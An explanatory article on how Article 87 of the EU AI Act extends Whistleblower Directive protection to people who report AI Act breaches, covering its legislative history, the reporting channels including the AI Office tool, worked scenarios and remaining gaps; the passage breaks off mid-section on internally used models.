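# How the European Parliament brought AI Act breaches under the EU Whistleblower Directive

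## What does the Whistleblower Directive protect, and why did the AI Act need to mention it?

Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends the existing Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), sets minimum protection for people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learn of through work. Article 87, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, is one sentence long and creates no protections of its own. The protection it gives an engineer at an AI company therefore depends almost entirely on the directive.

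The AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the draft on 21 April 2021. This *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk, and the final Act kept that scheme. The Act bans some uses, puts heavy requirements on high-risk ones such as software that screens job applicants, requires transparency about others, and leaves the rest mostly alone. It also has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Most duties fall on the provider, the company or person that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Council, which represents the member states' governments,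 adopted the Act on 21 May 2024. Its obligations take effect in stages, including on 2 August 2026 and 2 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly to companies in every member state. The Whistleblower Directive instead requires each government to pass national laws that put it into effect, a step known as transposition. An employee dismissed by a German company will therefore normally argue from the German whistleblower statute, not from the Directive. Article 26 gave governments until 17 December 2021, with two more years for one rule about medium-sized companies. Many missed the date. All 27 member states had passed a law by April 2026, but the Whistleblowing International Network considered none of them fully compliant (*EU Whistleblowing Monitor*, 2026). Article 25 also lets states give whistleblowers more protection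 than the Directive requires.

### Who qualifies

The Directive calls a whistleblower a "reporting person", and Article 4 defines the group broadly. It covers employees, civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone who works under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It also covers former staff, as well as job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. At an AI provider, that would include a freelance tester, a data labeller employed by a subcontractor, and a candidate who learned of a breach at an interview. The protection against retaliation also extends to people who help with a report, colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation at work because of it, and companies that the reporting person owns.

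Protection does not depend on citizenship. In a guide for would-be whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch, who work at the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with AI risk) and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, write that EU law must govern the working relationship. They read this as covering people in the EU on a foreign contract and people abroad on an EU one.

Everyone in the group got their information through their work and could suffer for it there, which the Directive calls a work-related context. The European Union's lawmakers explained in recital 36 (recitals are the paragraphs of a law's preamble, which guide interpretation but create no rights on their own) that whistleblowers need protection because they depend economically on the people they report. Ordinary customers do not depend on a company in this way, so the Directive does not protect a user who works out from a chatbot's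 answers that its provider is breaking the law.

Article 6 then protects reporting persons only if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true at the time of reporting and that it fell within the Directive's scope. Under Recital 32, someone who makes an honest mistake is still protected, and the motive for reporting is irrelevant. Someone who knowingly reports false information loses protection and, under Article 23, faces penalties.

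The Directive protects people who report a reasonable suspicion without proof, though recital 43 excludes unsubstantiated rumour and information that is already fully public. The breach need not have happened yet, provided it is very likely to happen. Article 5 also covers conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Both of these points matter for software, because the useful time to report a problem with a model is often before its release.

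### The three routes

A whistleblower can go straight to the employer or a public authority, but can go to the public only under certain conditions.

Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel that keeps the reporting person's identity confidential (Articles 8, 9 and 16). The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and have an impartial person or department follow it up. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the reporting person what it has done or plans to do. Smaller companies, including many AI start-ups, are mostly exempt, but their staff can report directly to an authority.

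The Directive lets anyone it covers report to a public authority, which it calls external reporting, without reporting internally first (Article 10). Governments argued about this rule until the last days of the negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a note from its presidency, records that member states' ambassadors gave their negotiators more flexibility on reporting channels on 6 March 2019, five days before the final session with Parliament. Under the resulting compromise, states must encourage people to report internally first where that would work and carries no risk of retaliation, but a person who skips this step keeps full protection. Each state names the authorities that receive reports. The deadlines resemble those for internal reports, except that an authority may take six months to give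 feedback in justified cases. An authority that lacks the power to act must pass the report to one that has it. People who report to EU bodies are protected on the same terms (Article 6(4)). This matters for AI because the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, has its own reporting tool.

Public disclosure covers a newspaper interview as well as a post on social media. Article 15 protects it in these situations:

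- The person reported externally, with or without an internal report first, and no appropriate action followed within the deadline.
- The person reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- The person reasonably believes that an external report would bring retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, say because the authority is colluding with the company or someone could destroy the evidence.

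The first of these is narrower than it looks. Recital 79 allows that an authority may have responded appropriately even if it closed the case because the breach was clearly minor. An employee who disagrees with that judgement and calls a journalist is taking a risk. The waiting time is a problem too, as a provider can easily release a model within three months. An employee who wants to speak before the release has to rely on the second or third ground, and a court may later take a different view of what was imminent. (Some countries have separate laws that protect people who talk to the press, and Article 15 leaves those alone.)

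### What protection consists of

Article 19 of the Directive bans retaliation in any form, including threats and attempts. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, bad references, cancelled contracts and compulsory psychiatric referrals. They also include industry-wide blacklisting, a real worry in AI, where only a handful of companies train the largest models.

The ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce if employees had to prove motive, because an employer who wants to punish a whistleblower will usually give some other reason in writing. Article 21(5) therefore reverses the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that he or she made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Under the stricter wording of Recital 93, the employer has to show that the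 measure had no link to the report at all. Employees who win are entitled to full compensation under national law, and courts can order interim relief while a case is running.

The Directive also protects reporting persons from liability. They do not break a confidentiality duty if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. On the same condition, they are immune from claims for defamation, breach of copyright and disclosure of trade secrets, among others (Article 21(7)). The immunity also covers how they obtained the material, for example by copying documents that the contract assigns to the company or by reading a co-worker's emails (Recital 92). Hacking and physical trespass are not covered and remain subject to national criminal law.

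AI staff would have to watch the necessity limit most closely. An engineer who hands over the test reports that show a breach should be safe. If she also copies the model's source code, which proves nothing more, the immunity does not cover the code. The Directive also does not override the rules on classified information or on lawyers' and doctors' confidentiality (Article 3).

Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit these rights, including through a clause that sends future disputes to private arbitration. A non-disclosure agreement remains valid for ordinary business secrets, but an employer cannot use it to stop or punish a report that meets the Directive's conditions.

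### A closed list of laws

The Directive protects people only if they report certain kinds of breaches of EU law. Article 2 names ten areas, including public procurement, financial services, product safety, the environment, consumer protection and the protection of personal data, and an annex lists the individual laws in each. The presidency described that list as exhaustive in its note of March 2019. The Directive also covers two broader categories, breaches that affect the EU's financial interests and breaches "relating to the internal market", such as violations of competition law.

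Under recital 19, a law that replaces one listed in the Directive's annex takes its place automatically. The AI Act replaced nothing, so EU lawmakers had to act. Under recital 107, they can specify in a new law that the Directive applies, or add the law to the annex. The annex includes the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates the largest online platforms, and later laws on crypto-assets and fluorinated greenhouse gases. The AI Act is not in the Directive's consolidated version of 30 December 2024, five months after the Act entered into force. Instead, Article 87 of the AI Act specifies that the Directive applies.

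Without that sentence, an employee who reported an AI Act breach would have risked their career on an untested argument that the breach was one "relating to the internal market", unless their state had extended its own law further, as Article 2(2) allows. The argument has some basis, because the phrase is loose and the European Parliament's summary of the 2021 proposal lists a single market for lawful and trustworthy AI among the proposal's aims. But if the phrase covered every law with a single-market aim, much of the annex would be redundant. The Commission did not read it that way either. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in the European criminal law journal eucrim, reports the Commission's statement that protection would not automatically apply to reports of AI Act infringements until 2 August 2026.

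Until that date, AI workers had partial protection at best. Koivula and Koch note that a concern about AI could already qualify if it also came under product safety, consumer protection or data protection. Suppose an engineer reported in early 2026 that her employer had trained a recruitment tool on applicants' medical records without any legal basis. Her report would have qualified, regardless of the use of AI, because the directive's annex lists the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

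Now suppose she had instead reported that her employer released one of the most capable general-purpose models without the safety evaluations that Article 55 of the AI Act has required since August 2025. If the failure involved no personal data, misled no consumer and broke no listed product-safety law, nothing in the Directive's annex covered it. She might have argued that she reasonably mistook it for a product-safety matter, since the test in Article 6 of the Directive covers mistakes about scope as well as mistakes of fact. But she would have been making that argument in court, after she had been dismissed.

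Koivula and Koch use a different example of what Article 87 adds, a powerful model with weak cybersecurity. This example is less clear-cut because the annex also lists EU law on network security, which binds cloud companies and some other digital services. Whether someone who reported the weakness was protected before August 2026 could depend on what else the provider sold.

### The proposal of April 2021

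The Commission could have closed this gap in its first draft. It had proposed the Whistleblower Directive three years earlier, and under recital 107, later laws in the Directive's policy areas should mention it where appropriate. The AI proposal was close to one of those areas, product safety, because it borrowed that field's use of technical standards and outside bodies to check high-risk systems before they go on sale. According to recital 8 of the Directive, whistleblowers are important in product safety because the businesses that make and distribute products are the main source of evidence about unsafe ones.

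Yet the proposal had rules on secrecy but no whistleblower clause. The European Parliament's side-by-side edition of the text shows that the Commission's Article 33 bound the staff of those outside bodies to professional secrecy about everything they learned in their work under the Act, except towards the national authorities that oversee such bodies. An inspector who found a provider hiding a dangerous fault could tell those authorities, but nothing in the proposal protected the inspector's job afterwards. Members of the European Parliament proposed a whistleblower clause in June 2022.

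## Who proposed the clause, who backed it, and how did it become Article 87?

In March 2022, Tiemo Wölken, a German member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), proposed one version of the clause to the Legal Affairs Committee. The committee left it out of its advice, but by then two other S&D members had proposed the same sentence to the committees in charge of the AI Act. Parliament adopted it in June 2023, and it became Article 87 with almost no change.

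### One sentence, proposed twice

Parliament had given the Commission's proposal to two committees jointly, one for the internal market and consumer protection and one for civil liberties. Each chose a rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report and then leads negotiations on it. They were Brando Benifei, an Italian from the S&D, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group. Other committees could send opinions, which the two lead committees were mostly free to ignore.

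Wölken proposed the clause in the Legal Affairs Committee as Amendment 859. It is dated 24 March 2022 in *165 Amendments of Tiemo WÖLKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* on Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records. The amendment added an Article 68a, which applied the Whistleblower Directive "to the reporting of breaches of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. Wölken also made far more ambitious proposals in the same package, including an EU agency for AI, compulsory codes of conduct, and access for trade unions to the documentation of any AI system used at their workplace.

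Benifei and Tudorache published their draft report on 20 April 2022. It added a chapter on remedies, with a right to complain to an authority and a right to go to court, but no whistleblower article. Those remedies were meant for people on whom AI was used, such as a job applicant rejected by a recruitment tool. In the version that Parliament later adopted, a person could complain only about an AI system "relating to him or her". An engineer who found that her employer had falsified the tool's test results would usually not meet that condition, because the tool had never assessed her. A right to complain also would not have stopped her employer from dismissing her afterwards.

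The whistleblower article reached the lead committees on 13 June 2022 as Amendment 2785, which proposed an Article 68d. Parltrack's *385 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2021/0106(COD)* and *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)* both list it, so the German Repasi and the Portuguese Leitão-Marques both signed it, and others may have too. Both sat with the S&D. Their text was identical to Wölken's apart from a footnote, and both had signed other amendments in his Legal Affairs package, so the group most likely reused its own text. It is not known which of them drafted it first, or whether an adviser did.

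Agence Europe reported that the two lead committees debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June. The whistleblower clause was a single sentence referring to an existing law, so it is unlikely to have taken up much of the meeting.

On the same day as Amendment 2785, Alexandra Geese, a German Green, proposed four articles on remedies, which are in Parltrack's *297 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2021/0106(COD)*. They would have let people harmed by an AI system sue its provider for compensation, and given authorities six months to decide on a complaint. None of the four dealt with whistleblowers. One of them, a right to be represented by a nonprofit, was also numbered 68d, so the committees had two proposed Articles 68d, which were unrelated and did not conflict.

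The Legal Affairs Committee adopted its opinion on 5 September 2022, by 17 votes to 1. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), drafted by the German conservative Axel Voss, includes new articles on complaints, court action, explanations of AI decisions and lawsuits by consumer groups. Several of these closely resemble Wölken's other amendments, including the deadlines of three months for a first response to a complaint and six months for a decision. Wölken's whistleblower article is missing, and the committee gave no reason. He and Repasi still voted for the opinion. Doing so risked little, since the lead committees already had the same sentence, and the omission is weak evidence that anyone opposed it.

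### The vote of June 2023

Benifei and Tudorache's final report (European Parliament, 2023) is dated 22 May 2023, according to Parltrack. The full Parliament adopted its negotiating mandate on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The whistleblower clause is Amendment 632 in the official text, which was published in January 2024 (European Parliament, 2024). It had moved from Article 68d to Article 68e, at the end of the remedies chapter, and its wording matched Amendment 2785 exactly.

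Those 499 votes were for the whole mandate, which contained more than 600 amendments. A member could have voted for it because of its limits on facial recognition without ever reading Article 68e, and the 28 who voted against it may not have objected to protecting whistleblowers.

Two recitals in the mandate also dealt with reporting. Under recital 84a, people should be able to report infringements to their national authority. Recital 77b extended the professional secrecy of the authorities' staff to reports from individuals, which matters to an employee whose name is on a report. The Directive already required confidentiality, so recital 77b mostly reinforced an existing safeguard.

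The signatures are most of the evidence of open support for the clause. All three known sponsors came from the S&D, which was also Benifei's group, and that presumably helped. No public statement from 2022 or 2023 for or against the clause is known from any other political group, any government, an industry association or a whistleblower organisation. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* welcomes the AI Office's reporting channel and urges other countries to follow the Commission's example, but it was written after the Act had become law and does not show that the organisation had asked for the clause.

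The silence has at least two plausible explanations. People may not have minded the clause much, because larger companies already had to run reporting channels and it added a subject to those channels without requiring new ones. Lobbyists and governments may also have been busy with rules that would cost them more, such as those on large general-purpose models. Both explanations could be true, and neither would mean that the clause was popular.

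### The list of professions

Parliament's recital to accompany the clause did not survive. Amendment 135, which would have become recital 84c, stated that the Directive had "full application" to "academics, designers, developers, project contributors, auditors, product managers, engineers and economic operators" who learn of breaches of EU law by an AI provider. It is unclear who wrote the recital, because Parliament published the amendment without an author or a justification, and neither Wölken's article nor Repasi's mentions any profession.

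Most people on the list did not need the recital, because the Directive's definition of a reporting person already covers employed engineers, employed product managers and self-employed auditors. The recital would have given them something to show a nervous colleague or a judge, but no new right.

Academics and project contributors are the less obvious cases. A university researcher whom a provider pays to test a model is probably a reporting person already. If she instead tests the model from her university office, through the public website, she still learns of the breach through her work, but her employer is the university and the provider cannot dismiss her. To qualify, she would probably have to show that she could face retaliation at the university, for example because the provider funds her department.

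An unpaid programmer who contributes to a provider's open-source project is in a similar position. The Directive covers volunteers, but it is debatable whether someone who occasionally sends in code from home counts as one. Recital 84c did not mention any working relationship, so both the researcher and the programmer could have cited it. They would still have had to satisfy the Directive's articles, since a recital cannot widen them. A court might well have used the list to decide a doubtful case like the programmer's, but the list would have been much less likely to protect a researcher with no connection to the provider.

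"Economic operators" fit the Directive even less well. In EU product law the term covers businesses that make, import or sell a product, but only a human being can be a reporting person under the Directive. A company is protected only through its connection to such a person, for instance because the whistleblower owns it. Being on the list would therefore not have protected an importer that reported a faulty AI system in its own name.

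Recital 84c could also have done some harm because it referred only to breaches by a provider, while the AI Act also places duties on deployers, the companies and public bodies that use AI systems. For example, a bank clerk who reports that her bank is misusing a credit-scoring system is reporting a breach by a deployer, which Article 68e covered but the recital did not mention. The recital's list also left out data labellers, testers and job applicants, all of whom the Directive can protect. An employer's lawyer could have argued that Parliament omitted them on purpose. Without the recital, nobody has to answer that argument, though it ought to fail anyway because the Directive's definition is much broader than the list.

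On balance, losing the list did little harm. Academics and open-source contributors lost a useful argument, but everyone else kept their protection under the Directive.

### From Article 68e to Article 87

The Council approved its position in December 2022, six months before Parliament's vote, and that text appears to have had no whistleblower article. This left Parliament's sentence as the only text on the subject in the trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) set the three institutions' versions of the Act side by side during those talks.

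The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. Member states' ambassadors endorsed the compromise text on 2 February 2024, and Parliament approved the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. No public account describes how the negotiators dealt with the whistleblower clause or whether Parliament gave anything up for it. The Council's acceptance does not prove that governments were enthusiastic about the clause, because they had already agreed to the Directive and to a nearly identical clause in another digital law.

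In the final wording, as reprinted on the EU law website Springlex, Article 87 applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. The introduction to the clause, now recital 172, mentions no professions. It states that whistleblowers on infringements of the Act "should be protected under the Union law", so the Directive should apply.

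The switch from "breaches" to "infringements" was probably made for consistency. "Breach" is the Directive's word, but the Commission's draft of the AI Act had used "infringement" in its passage on penalties, and Parliament's amendments on complaints used it too. Article 87 applies the whole Directive, including its definition of a breach, which also covers circumventing a rule. An employer who argued that "infringement" is narrower would therefore seem to have a weak case.

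The whistleblower clause survived the negotiations more intact than the other provisions in the remedies chapter. Negotiators dropped Parliament's proposal for a separate right to take a national authority to court. They narrowed its proposed right to an explanation, which became Article 86. The right to complain became Article 85 and is now open to any person or company with grounds to suspect an infringement. The whistleblower clause may have been easier to agree on because it set up no new procedure and gave authorities no tasks beyond those the Directive had already created.

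### The model in the Digital Markets Act

The sentence predates the AI Act. Article 43 of the 2022 Digital Markets Act has the same heading as Amendment 2785 and nearly the same text. The only substantive difference is that Article 43 refers to "all breaches". The internal market committee had also led Parliament's work on the Digital Markets Act, so its members knew the wording.

It is harder to establish whether they copied the wording from the Digital Markets Act. Negotiators settled the Act on 24 March 2022, the same date as Wölken's amendment, so he cannot have worked from the finished law. Repasi and Leitão-Marques could have consulted the agreed text by June. None of the three is known to have explained where the wording came from. Still, copying or a shared source is a better explanation than coincidence.

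Article 51 of the Digital Markets Act also added that law to the Directive's annex, and recital 103 gives legal certainty as the reason. The AI Act has no such provision. The EU's 2023 regulation on crypto-assets has both the clause and the annex amendment, and its clause already had the word "infringements".

| Text | Term for a violation | Lists professions | Adds the law to the Directive's annex |
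|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act, 2022 | all breaches | No | Yes |
| Crypto-assets regulation, 2023 | infringements | No | Yes |
| Parliament's AI Act mandate, 2023 | breaches | Yes, in a recital | No |
| AI Act, 2024 | infringements | No | No |

The missing entry in the Whistleblower Directive's annex is odd, because the same members, Repasi and Leitão-Marques, twice proposed adding the AI Act to the annex of another directive. Their Amendments 2783 and 2999 concerned Directive 2020/1828, under which consumer organisations can sue on behalf of groups of consumers. Parliament's mandate has the same mismatch. Amendment 631 added the AI Act to the consumer directive's annex, but Amendment 632 applied the Whistleblower Directive without changing its annex. The final Act kept this arrangement, with the consumer entry in Article 110.

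Nobody involved seems to have explained the difference in public. The drafters may have thought one sentence was enough. Recital 107 of the Whistleblower Directive gives that view some support, since it treats a clause in the new law and an entry in the annex as alternatives. Or they may have copied half of a two-part formula without noticing the other half. Either way, the annex will not bring the AI Act into a national whistleblower law that relies on it for its list of EU laws.

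## What can someone inside an AI provider now do?

Since 2 August 2026, people who work for or with an AI provider can report an infringement of the AI Act to their employer, a national authority or the AI Office, and the Whistleblower Directive protects them if the employer retaliates. This applies only to duties that already bind the provider, and EU lawmakers have postponed some of the largest ones until 2027 and 2028.

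### What changed on 2 August 2026

Article 87 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, because it is not among the exceptions listed in Article 113. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, had amended the Act when it came into force on 27 July. Its text, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, changes some of those exceptions but keeps the general date. It amends no article between Articles 77 and 95, so the wording of Article 87 also stayed the same.

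The Whistleblower Directive's annex still has no entry for AI. The omnibus could easily have added the AI Act to it, but it amends only the AI Act itself and two other regulations, on civil aviation and machinery.

On 2 August the Commission also gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Whistleblowers need these powers almost as much as they need protection, since there is little point in risking a job to inform an office that cannot act. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of the most capable models got extra questions about Article 55, which covers safety evaluations and cybersecurity, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers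 from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can fine a provider for a false or misleading answer under Article 101, so an employee who knows that an answer was false can report that too.

Protection under Article 87 seems to depend on when a person reports, whatever the date of the infringement. An employee who reported in September that her employer had broken Article 55 in March should therefore be covered, because Article 55 was already in force in March. Someone who reported in June and lost her job in September is in a worse position. She could use an argument from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) maintains that the AI Act is a product-safety law, so the Directive covered it all along. The Commission took the opposite view, so repeating the report after 2 August would have been safer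 than relying on this argument.

### Which duties are already in force

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most of the bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
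| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The postponed duties matter most to people at companies that make high-risk software. Suppose a developer of a recruitment tool discovers in December 2026 that her employer has faked its accuracy tests. The Act's accuracy requirement does not bind the employer for another year, so she has no infringement of that requirement to report. The Directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", and by the autumn of 2027 she might have a decent argument that this one is. Even then, the employer could point out that a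 tool already on the market on 2 December 2027 comes under the new rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. She would do better to check whether the same facts show a breach of data protection or consumer law.

An employee of a company that makes an image generator is better placed. The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers apps designed to undress people in photographs. Under recital 12 of the omnibus, it also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. Staff usually know whether the safeguards work, which outsiders have to guess.

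### An engineer with a security concern

Suppose an engineer in Germany works for the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models. The company released the model in the EU in spring 2026, and Article 55 requires it to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The engineer has found that dozens of contractors can copy the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, and that nobody checks the access logs.

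She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. The logs establish the facts. It is harder to judge whether they amount to a breach, because Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of security without giving a figure. She could compare the company's controls with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance. An internal memo in which the company's own security team calls the controls inadequate would be stronger support for her belief. If the AI Office later decides that the controls were adequate, she stays protected as long as her belief was reasonable. A general feeling that the company is careless would probably not be enough.

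Koivula and Koch advise people in her position to see a lawyer early, write a dated timeline and keep to facts. They also suggest doing any research on a private device and photographing a work screen instead of taking a screenshot, which the employer might detect. The Directive protects her only for information she reasonably thinks necessary to reveal the breach, so a photograph of a working password would be much harder to justify than one of the list of people with access.

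Her employer's internal channel may be the quickest way to get the weakness fixed, though using it also alerts the company that somebody has noticed. She doesn't have to use it first. In Germany, she can go straight to the external reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice, which has a secure portal and advises people before they report.

That office cannot enforce Article 55, however, because the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models. It would need to send her report to the Commission, but the Whistleblower Directive may not require it to. An authority without the power to act must forward a report to the "competent authority", which Article 5(14) defines as a national one. Authorities must forward reports to EU bodies only where EU or national law provides for it (Article 11(2)(f)). She should ask the office what it will do with her report before she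 files it.

### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

She can also write to the AI Office directly. Its whistleblower tool, launched on 24 November 2025, is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises itself. They can report in any EU language and attach documents. They can also stay anonymous throughout, reading updates and answering follow-up questions in a secure inbox.

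According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI commented on drafts of the tool's policies, so it is not neutral, and it says it cannot verify these protections in practice. People outside the EU can also use the tool, but a Californian on a Californian contract would get the confidentiality without the EU's protection against retaliation.

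The tool also accepts reports about conduct that may not infringe the Act but could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. The Directive therefore may not protect every report the tool accepts.

The AI Office runs two other channels that are easy to confuse with the whistleblower tool.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the provider | General-purpose AI models, and AI systems the AI Office supervises | Yes |
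| Complaints tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | AI systems the AI Office supervises, but not the duties in Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Downstream complaints channel (Article 89(2)) | Companies whose AI systems are built on another company's model | The duties in Articles 53 to 55 | No |

Using the complaints tool would be a bad mistake for the engineer. The European Commission requires complainants to identify themselves, and the tool does not cover breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties for general-purpose AI models. The tool suits, for example, a customer who thinks a model provider's own chatbot breaks the transparency rules.

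The downstream channel covers Article 55, but an employee cannot use it because she is not a company. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* adds that a company can access the file on a complaint against it as part of its defence. A start-up would therefore have to think hard before using the channel against its main supplier.

### The AI Office or a national authority?

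Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could then refer the case to Brussels. They wrote this before the AI Office had its own reporting tool, and their advice now looks too cautious as far as dismissal is concerned. Article 6(4) of the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies "under the same conditions as persons who report externally". The engineer gets the same ban on retaliation, reversed burden of proof and immunity for disclosing secrets whether she reports to a national authority or an EU body.

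The advice still has some merit, because the Directive's rules on handling reports, including the deadlines, bind only national authorities. The AI Office has voluntarily made similar promises, so if it answers late, the engineer can't invoke a deadline in the Directive. National authorities must also help whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, and in some countries they can certify that a person qualifies for protection, which would be useful in court.

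However, only the AI Office can act on the model's weights, and some national authorities do not accept anonymous reports. The AI Office therefore seems the better place to start with a concern about Article 55. The Directive does not stop a whistleblower from reporting to a national authority as well, and she has good reason to if she might later want to talk to a journalist. But more people would then handle information that could identify her.

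### The reply she is owed

According to eucrim, the AI Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide whether it is competent within fourteen working days. It then gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. If the engineer had reported on Monday 7 September 2026, she could have expected confirmation by 16 September and the decision by 25 September. The feedback would have been due in December, or in March 2027 in an exceptional case.

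She may get less feedback than she hopes for. For national authorities, the Directive defines feedback as information on the action planned or taken and the reasons for it. If the AI Office applies the same standard, it could meet its deadline by telling her that it has sent the provider some questions, even if the contractors still have access to the weights.

### If she is dismissed

Suppose the company dismisses her in October and calls it a reorganisation. She would sue in a German labour court under the German whistleblower statute, if it covers reports about the AI Act. Once she shows that she made a report and lost her job, the company has to justify the dismissal, for instance with a redundancy plan that named her post before she reported.

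Reporting anonymously makes her dismissal less likely, but it can also make a dismissal harder to challenge. The Directive protects people who report anonymously and are identified later, but she has to prove that the report was hers, so she should keep the confirmation and her access to the inbox. The company will probably argue that it did not know who had reported. If the company can prove that, it is hard to see how the dismissal could have been retaliation.

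If she wins, she is entitled to compensation, but whether she gets her old job back depends on the country. Koivula and Koch list reinstatement and back pay among the remedies. Under recital 94 of the Directive, reinstatement can be an appropriate remedy for a dismissal, but none of the Directive's articles requires it.

### When she can go to the press

A whistleblower may go public if no appropriate action follows her report within three months. But Article 15 requires her to have first reported "externally", which the Directive defines as reporting to a competent national authority. If she wrote only to the AI Office, the company's lawyers could argue that the three months never started.

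She would answer that Article 6(4) gives her the same protection as someone who reported externally. It would also be strange if she lost the right to go public by reporting to the only authority that could act. Her reading seems the better one, but no court is known to have ruled on it. Reporting to the German office at the same time would avoid the argument.

She does not have to wait if she reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger. Evidence that an outsider was already copying the weights would make a strong case, because nobody can recall a stolen copy and the damage could be irreversible. If the controls have been weak for a year and nothing has happened, it is harder to argue that the danger is imminent. In either case she should leave out the technical details. A newspaper can report that the company failed to guard its model without explaining how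 to get in. Disclosing those details could help a thief, and she could lose the immunity.

### Use of the tool so far

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many people have used the whistleblower tool, and the Commission's page about it gives none. There is also no publicly known case since August 2026 of someone relying on Article 87, either in court or in the press.

Four months is a short time, so this is weak evidence that people are not reporting. Even someone who wrote to the AI Office on 2 August might not get feedback until February 2027, and a lawsuit over a dismissal would take longer. Successful confidential reports may also never become public. The EU's regular statistics may not help, because Article 27 of the Directive provides for member states to count the reports that national authorities receive but does not require the AI Office to count its own.

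## What does Article 87 leave unprotected or uncertain?

Article 87 protects people who report infringements of the AI Act, so it offers little to someone who reports a danger that the Act does not regulate. The hardest legal question is whether it covers reports about models that a company uses only internally. Most AI staff outside the EU probably get no protection from retaliation, and protection for staff inside the EU depends on how well their country has transposed the Directive.

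### Dangers that break no rule

An employee can be right that a product is dangerous and still have no infringement to report. The safety duties in Article 55 bind only providers of models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Providers of smaller general-purpose models mainly have to document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. If an engineer at a start-up finds that its small model gives usable instructions for making a poison, and her managers release it anyway, they may not have breached the Act.

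She has some room for argument, because the Directive covers reasonable suspicions and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. If the start-up had disguised the size of its training run to stay below the threshold, her report would probably qualify for protection. But she has to point to a rule whose purpose the company defeated. Article 1 of the AI Act sets the general aim of a high level of protection for health and safety, but a court is unlikely to accept that defeating that aim is enough, because almost any worry about AI would then count.

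The gap is much smaller for the most capable models. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. An employee who sees the company ignore such a danger can usually report a breach of that duty. Her claim to protection is weaker if the company assessed the danger properly and she only thinks its conclusion is too optimistic.

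Some national laws also go beyond the Directive by protecting people whether or not the company they report has broken an EU law. France protects people who report a threat to the public interest, and Ireland protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety. The start-up engineer would be better protected in either country than in one that adopts only the Directive's minimum.

### Models used only inside the company

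A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write software or help train the next model, and may never release it. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether someone who reports a risk arising only from internal use would qualify for protection.

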